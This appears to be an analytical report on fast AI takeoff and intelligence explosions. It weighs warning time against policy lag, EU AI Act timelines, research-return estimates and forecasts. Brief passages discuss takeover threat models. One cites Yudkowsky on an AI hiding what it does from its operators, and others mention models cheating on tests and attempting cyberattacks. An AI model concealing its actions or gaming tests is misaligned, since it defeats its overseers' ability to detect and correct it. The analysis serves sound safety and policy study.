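# Fast AI takeoff and the problem of getting warning in time to change policy

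## The argument and the terms it uses

In writing on AI safety, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long such a period would last. If it took decades, governments could watch AI systems improve, argue about the dangers and pass laws in the usual way. If it took a few months, they might still be holding hearings when it ended. The second possibility gives rise to an argument about policy, which runs in four steps:

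1. AI could pass from tolerable to dangerous in months or less.
2. Governments need longer than that to get from a first sign of danger to an enforced rule.
3. Most of the evidence that would convince them will not exist until the dangerous capability does.
4. So a policy that waits for the evidence comes too late.

The conclusion does not follow without the third premise, which is easy to overlook. If strong evidence of a danger turned up ten years ahead, it would hardly matter whether the last stretch of progress took five years or five weeks, because lawmakers would already have had ten years to act. The first premise is only that AI *could* change this fast, so the conclusion is conditional too. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a one in ten chance can still take the argument as a reason to prepare.

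*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a recent version of the argument that governments have to prepare for a fast AI takeoff before it starts. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI, which squeezes years of progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during one would outrun normal policymaking, and that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. They call the evidence for an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and do not predict one, but they think the stakes justify acting on the evidence anyway. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it is about.

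Some people go further than step 4 and conclude that policy is hopeless. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think this is premature. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, they report that the question of whether it is too late to avert disaster has become much more prominent in AI policy circles, and that some in the AI safety community have given up on a political solution. The argument doesn't support that conclusion either, since step 4 is about policy that *waits*.

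### Speed and continuity

Definitions of takeoff differ mostly in what counts as the end. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, define takeoff as starting when AI first comes near human level. It ends when AI far exceeds human abilities in almost all areas or, in an alternative definition, when AI does almost all economically productive work. Those two endpoints could be years apart, given how slowly businesses adopt new tools. The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are generally ambiguous. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will take six months or six years may therefore be using different endpoints.

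In the rest of this report, a fast takeoff means one that lasts months or less. Speed is separate from continuity, which is whether AI passes through the levels in between or skips them in a single jump. Progress can be both smooth and fast, though people often assume that smooth progress will leave enough time. If some measure of ability doubled every two weeks for half a year, a graph of it would show no jump, but the measure would end up about 8,000 times higher than it began. A jump can also be harmless if it is small and happens in the middle of a slow decade.

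Smoothness does help in one way, because it guarantees that weaker versions of a dangerous system exist first and somebody could in principle test them. How much that helps depends on speed, since faster progress leaves less time before stronger versions replace the weaker ones.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would give safety researchers time to study something close to the real threat, whereas today they must guess at its form. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps until public support matched or exceeded the support for work on climate change, and the total effort on safety might grow by a factor of hundreds. Most of this help would not arrive in a fast takeoff.

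### Warning time and policy lag

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause or enable catastrophic harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons, or fully automating AI research. Such a capability could appear before a takeoff. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as cyber and mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general. A government may therefore face dangerous capabilities one at a time, each with its own first signs.

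Warning time is the time between the first observable sign of a dangerous capability and the arrival of that capability. Policy lag is the time from the same first sign to an enforced rule. It has two parts, the time to convince the people who decide and the time to legislate and enforce. A warning is useful only if

**warning time > time to convince + time to legislate and enforce**

In an invented example, testers see the first sign of a capability two years before it would arrive at the present pace of progress. Officials need six months to accept that the danger is real and another twelve to get a rule working, so the lag is eighteen months and the rule takes effect six months before the capability arrives. If AI progress is twice as fast, the warning time shrinks to one year while the lag stays the same, and the rule comes six months too late. At ten times the pace, the warning time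 is about ten weeks, and the capability arrives before officials have accepted that the danger is real.

The example assumes that governments do not speed up with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defends that assumption. If every process in history ran faster by the same factor, only the dates would change. But people do not think or learn faster when their machines improve, and many institutions keep fixed schedules, so faster technology has the same effect as slower people. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In another version, the century still takes a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

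The paper also gives a real example of delay from the Covid pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorization of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill suggests that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI advisers might shorten delays like this, but MacAskill expects human thinking and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck.

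The two sides of the inequality move together. Counting from an earlier sign gives a longer warning time, but early signs tend to be weak, so people take longer to be convinced by them. This is the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

### How long a rule takes

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, illustrates how large the right-hand side can be. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Most of its duties started later. In 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software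 for sorting job applications or scoring exams. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists their new start dates as December 2027 for a set of sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The second date had been August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
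| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on it | 2 years 8 months |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 4 months |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | 3 years 10 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 4 months |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement starts | 5 years 4 months |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses | 6 years 8 months |
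| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | 7 years 4 months |

So passing the law took less than half the time. Much of the rest has gone on technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. The Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Chan and colleagues write that in 2023, the year of the political agreement, the best AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. The best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours to days.

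The Act is a rough measure of policy lag. It understates the lag because counting from the proposal leaves out the time it took to convince the Commission that a law was needed. But it overstates the lag for a narrow rule about one capability, which should take less time than such an enormous law. The chapter most relevant here, on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, was not in the 2021 proposal. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, and its duties have applied since August 2025, well before those for high-risk systems.

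The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also shows how quickly the same institutions can act. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes the international outcry that followed. The amendment added such tools to the eight practices that the Act already prohibited, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban took effect less than a year after the outcry began, but enforcement is patchy. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

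Several things made this case easy. The ban was narrow, and lawmakers already had a bill to work with. The Commission had published the omnibus package on 19 November 2025, before the outcry, and the amendment was in force by 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most importantly, the harm had already happened, and its victims could be identified. A capability that nobody has misused yet has no victims, which is the difficulty step 3 describes.

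The United States reacted even faster to something closer to a dangerous capability, but it did not make an enforceable rule. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, and withheld it from the public because of the threat it posed to cybersecurity. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces an executive order issued about eight weeks later to that announcement. The order sets up a voluntary program that gives the federal government access to the most advanced models 30 days in advance. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would hinder the American lead over China. Convincing the government took only about eight weeks, but it has not yet passed and enforced a law.

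### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind (quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotes from Good). Good does not say in this passage how long this would take.

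Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question of duration at the center. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, gives its three categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Of the fast case Bostrom wrote that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", a line that a blog's chapter notes, *Superintelligence* (2020), pick out. Bostrom's model is a fraction:

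**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Bostrom's crossover is the point at which most of the effort starts to come from the AI itself. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, so growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as steeply. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely and that a slow one could not be excluded. The reading-group notes reconstructed the argument in ten steps and concluded that it did not hold. The step they described as most controversial was the claim that strong progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or bring the crossover close.

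Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, argued at length about takeoff speed with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side from Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and that this lesser AI would already transform the world.

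Christiano also offered a definition that an observer could check. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, Christiano's starting point, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff would thus be an economic upheaval, and the definition doesn't specify how fast things go once the first one-year doubling has begun. But a slow takeoff would give some years of unmistakable signs. If Christiano is right, step 3 of the argument is doubtful.

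Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that lesser systems will come first but denied that their effects will be in proportion to their abilities. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, it was almost critical but was producing far less power. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to behave, while one that can hide everything may not, so a small gain in ability can completely change how an AI behaves. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until the world ended abruptly.

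Christiano had also written that by the time very powerful AI emerged, everyone would probably be "freaking out" already. Yudkowsky replied that Covid was a fairly predictable and highly visible disaster, yet the drug regulator kept moving slowly and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories. If Covid is a fair guide, a smooth takeoff would lengthen the warning time without much shortening the time to convince.

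Another objection to measuring takeoff by output is that the warning may come late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part starts so small that it can grow steadily for years without noticeably changing the total. Suppose it makes up 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold each year while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth is then about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. A government relying on output for warning would notice nothing unusual until the second year, and would then have about a year left to change policy.

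## How quickly AI capabilities could jump

The first step of the argument, that AI could go from tolerable to dangerous in months or less, requires a reason for progress to speed up so much. The usual reason given is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The idea goes back to I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines, and economists have begun to quantify it.

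### The feedback loop

The largest AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If an AI system could do a researcher's job, a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. They base this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) and on a set of AI research tasks where models used about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including what now serves customers.

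This workforce would improve the software behind the next generation of AI, meaning its algorithms, training data and code. Better software lets the company run more copies on the same chips or makes each copy more capable, and either way the workforce can do more research. Better chips would help too, but they need factories that take years to build, whereas a company can use a better model for research almost at once. Most of the analysis therefore concerns software improvements with a fixed stock of chips.

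AI systems can't yet do all of AI research and development. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Returns to research effort

A feedback loop does not always make progress accelerate. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, yet progress in chips stayed fairly steady because each advance is harder to find than the last. Whether automated AI research would accelerate depends on whether the feedback is stronger than this growing difficulty. The returns to research effort, written r, measure this. If doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

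Suppose AI systems do all the research and double the efficiency of their own software. Their developer can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling is harder.

- If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty. The next doubling takes less time, the one after that less still, and progress accelerates.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
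- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop fizzles out.

In the standard model, which economists built to study innovation in general, the growth rate follows a simple formula:

**growth rate of software quality = c × (software quality)^(λ − β)**

Here λ is how strongly extra researchers speed up the work, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, c is a constant, and r is λ divided by β. The growth rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

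Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort, and compared it with gains in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.2, which just excludes 1. The other two intervals include 1, and one goes down to 0.38. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of about 1.25, from an earlier survey of fields such as computer vision and computer chess.

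Chan and colleagues use the estimates to project how quickly software would improve. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months. By the end, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

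The calculation starts from full automation, holds r constant, and leaves out any shortage of compute (computing power) or data. A few of its other choices also matter:

- Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold pace would take about 23 months, so this makes little difference.
- Software is only part of AI progress. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a simulation of the same loop, assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from more compute. If that is right, a tenfold pace in software means roughly a five- or sixfold pace overall.
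- The first doubling takes as long as it does today, as if replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones brought no immediate gain. This makes the timetable too slow, unless compute holds the new researchers back.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In those 17 months, software would advance about as far as it now does in 40, which is fast but still comprehensible. A government that started work on the day of full automation might have had time to pass something like the EU's nudification ban, but far too little for the whole AI Act. After that, each doubling would take only weeks.

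These estimates of r are uncertain. Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas travel between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding compute very quickly, and some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in little ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical record suggests. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise r.

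Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Their inputs for it imply an r of about 0.96, just on the other side of the threshold.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million more researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Or they might think harder before each experiment and learn more with the chips they have.

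In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. They used this data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

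Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data. When they measured compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so an explosion on a fixed stock of chips looked possible. Their second version assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so it counted how many near-frontier experiments a company has the compute to run. The elasticity was then −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing, and an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as the field advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

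Neither result is very solid. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), is that 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That ratio of 9 to 1 is 27 times as high as the one Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two estimates may count different things.

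In a middle case, more labour always helps but compute counts for more. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of the companies' research spending. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips brings only a third of the benefit, and all of the estimates of r have to be divided by three. This puts every central estimate below 1, including the 1.9 for language models. The numbers behind the tenfold pace come from the same paper as this rough correction, which would cancel the acceleration.

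But a compute bottleneck can come too late to matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula in which labour and compute are mild complements, so that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. At that speed, a year of progress would still take only 12 days. Nobody has a good estimate of how high the limit actually is.

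### Data, and tests that take time

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has depended less on such text, because models generate their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed. AI research suits this method well, because an AI agent can change some code, run it, and measure whether training got faster.

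Testing a hypothesis in biology may take weeks of laboratory work. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for improvements by testing hypotheses. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time in a digital domain and about 900 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long. Intelligence helps an agent choose experiments but does not make them run faster.

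A takeoff could therefore be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop only needs abilities that help to improve algorithms, and that these could accelerate while abilities of wider economic value do not. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would still carry risks. Cyberattack abilities could be among the first to improve, because much of the work is digital and quick to check.

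### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose AI can do all the work in a research project instantly, except for work that takes up a tenth of the project's time. The project then goes ten times as fast, and getting better at the work AI already does can't speed it up further. To make it twenty times as fast, AI has to take over half of the remaining human work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model by separating two effects of better technology: AI does more research per unit of compute, and fewer tasks remain that only humans can do. Most estimates of r concern efficiency and provide little evidence about how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck, but they note that nobody has data on which tasks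 will be hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Progress would speed up sharply in the parts where AI is useful and then stall, either because other parts hold it back or because there is nothing left to gain. For example, if a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no amount of research can more than double its speed. Outside observers might be unable to distinguish the start of a growth spurt from the start of an explosion.

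### Training runs and the length of a generation

If the calculation behind the 17-month figure is continued past nine doublings, it gives infinitely many doublings within about 19 months. Nobody expects this to happen. The result arises because the equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new model has to finish training before it can help build the next one, and a large training run can take three months or more.

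In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines what happens when AI improves in steps. He calls the time each step takes the generation time, and proves that capabilities can go to infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. This holds however much each generation improves on the last. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capabilities never become infinite.

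One of his examples is an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers that run on them do all the work of improving them. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings go as before. The speed then never becomes infinite, but computers still get 16 times as fast each year.

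Ord thinks it particularly likely that each generation of AI will take some minimum time to develop, and he sketches an intelligence explosion in four phases. Progress first grows at its human pace, then speeds up as AI takes over the research, then continues at a fast but steady machine pace, and finally levels off. A government would be caught unprepared in the second phase, and we can't tell from the theory how long that phase would last.

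If each generation takes at least about three months, a six-month takeoff has room for only two, and each would have to be a huge jump. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. Developers can get around this minimum by improving a model after its main training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also argues that runs could get shorter and shorter, since better algorithms have always made training more efficient. It is unclear how far this can go.

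### Where the loop stands now

All of this concerns what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while humans still do much of the work. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

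The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and Claude's score had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was probably close to zero. This works out to about 9% per point, though the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

However, the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.9 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and Anthropic would already be above it, based on the engineers' reports. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest points may be worth much more.

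### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI research becomes automated in 2027. Its members had since moved their forecasts later, but in November 2026 they moved them earlier, mainly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

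Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

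They used six methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
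| A toy model that assumes a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7x acceleration now | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree quite well, but the methods are not independent. Several use Anthropic's reports about itself, and the full model now depends heavily on METR's estimate. METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3x to 3x. When the forecasters also required the model to match a 1.2x acceleration in May, its date moved later. The model gave under 4% probability to what happened, so it may be a bad model. If so, keeping only the few runs that fit would not obviously fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

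Still, forecasters whom many people considered alarmist had underestimated the acceleration. But their dates are for when AI could replace the researchers. How fast AI would improve after that still depends on r and on the bottlenecks.

### The slower view

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists three claims that people tend to accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and dramatically speed up progress, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. A sceptic can accept the earlier claims and still reject the later ones.

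Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this acceleration will happen. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said that they disagreed mainly about the software-only loop. For an explosion to happen, AI systems would have to keep getting more progress from a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, over many orders of magnitude, until ten years of progress fit into about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. According to Patel's summary, Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

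The evidence on r gives this view a good deal of support. Software has always progressed alongside rapidly growing compute, so nobody has seen how fast it would progress without that growth. The estimates of r that imply an explosion mostly leave out compute, and the simplest correction lowers them to below 1. What looks like the start of an explosion could be a temporary speedup in the parts of AI research that are easiest to check. Power and capital may also limit the growth of compute, as may local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. AI could still be impressive if this view is right. The pace of progress could double, as it apparently has at Anthropic, and then remain at that level.

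Nobody can rule this out, but even Erdil's 20% is high enough to support the first step of the argument. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that a serious plan was needed either way.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to a later step in the argument. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast society changes more than progress in capabilities does. Kapoor and Narayanan gave the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. A hospital or a court, for example, does not reorganize as soon as a better model is released. On this view, even very fast progress inside an AI company would reach the rest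 of the world slowly, and people would have time to respond.

This argument is convincing for effects that need many people to change how they work, such as mass unemployment. It is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal group can use a model that is excellent at cyberattack, and a company can hand its research over to AI, without anyone else adopting it. Governments are also among the organizations that are slow to change, so they may still be adapting when these capabilities are in use.

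### Observations that would separate the views

The two sides make different predictions about things that someone could measure:

| Measurement | If a software-driven explosion is coming | If the slower view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress at a company whose compute stops growing | Continues or speeds up | Slows down |
| Effect of doubling AI researchers on the same chips | Much faster progress | Little change |
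| Research gain per ECI point | Rises well past the threshold | Levels off below it |
| Time between generations of models | Keeps falling | Settles at some months |
| Progress on tasks that are slow or hard to check | Follows coding and mathematics | Falls far behind |

The first two rows are the most informative because they bear directly on compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much they achieve, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

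Some of the obvious measures are less useful. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, could rise toward infinity without an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that this would only mean that the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions don't separate his view from Kokotajlo's, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, and it could presumably do these things too. The AI Futures Project's forecast is a better test. It will have failed if AI companies still prefer to keep their human researchers when 2028 begins, though r could still be above 1.

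AI companies hold nearly all of the useful data internally. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on how large that share is.

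## Why dangerous capabilities may be noticed late

Faster progress would leave less time between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival, even if tests were perfect. Existing tests also have serious faults, which would delay the first sign even if progress were slow.

### What speed does by itself

Faster progress shortens the warning in proportion. Suppose testers see the first sign of a dangerous capability when it is 12 months away at the historical pace. If progress holds steady at twice that pace, the warning lasts six months, and at ten times that pace it lasts about five weeks. Across METR's range for the present pace at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, it would last between four and nine months.

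If automated research makes progress accelerate, the warning is shorter than the starting pace suggests. Say the pace starts at 2x and doubles every six months. The progress made after t months, counted in months at the historical pace, is then

**progress = (12 / ln 2) × (2^(t/6) − 1)**

At the accelerating pace, AI makes 12 months' worth of progress in about 4.6 months. Acceleration also makes noticing a danger early less useful. If testers had seen the sign 24 months' worth of progress ahead instead of 12, they would have gained six months at a constant 2x pace but only about three at the accelerating pace, because AI would be moving faster through the last 12 months' worth.

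Testers work to a schedule, so a sign of dangerous capabilities may appear when nobody is looking for it. Suppose a company tests every three months and needs two weeks to get the results. In the worst case, the sign appears just after one round of tests and nobody knows about it for three and a half months.

| Pace of progress | Warning time | Time left when the results arrive, in the worst case |
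|---|---|---|
| 1x | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 2x | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| 2x, doubling every six months | 4.6 months | About 1 month |
| 10x | 1.2 months | None (the capability arrives about 10 weeks before the results) |

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can realistically take two weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least one to two weeks for a run of METR's best-known test. The thousand or so attempts could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. To test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. If AI progress were ten times faster than normal, two weeks would bring almost five months' worth of ordinary progress.

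Safety margins shrink in the same way. A developer might promise to add safeguards once its models are within six months of a dangerous capability, measured at the historical pace. If progress were 10 times faster, the models would get there in about 18 days, so the safeguards would have to be ready beforehand. Testing more often wouldn't lengthen that margin.

Something like this delay may already have happened. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If AI progress were running at twice its ordinary speed, more than seven months' worth of ordinary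 progress would occur in that time.

### Stages that pass too quickly to study

People often learn about dangerous failures from harmless ones. A model that tries to break into a network and gets stuck halfway has done no damage, and researchers can find out how it got that far and which defences stopped it. Suppose models spend eight months able to start such attacks but not finish them at the historical pace of progress. If progress were ten times faster, this stage would last about 24 days, which is hardly enough time to run the experiments, let alone publish them and have others check them.

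The stage at which a model attempts the attack but fails in an instructive way might also fall between two models, as Ord warned. If a new model comes out every three months and progress is 10 times faster than usual, each model is two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead of the last. The old model could then be unable to attempt the attack while the new one succeeds.

Capability gains between models are already uneven. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview about eight points above Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Mythos's hacking abilities also alarmed the American government into issuing an executive order.

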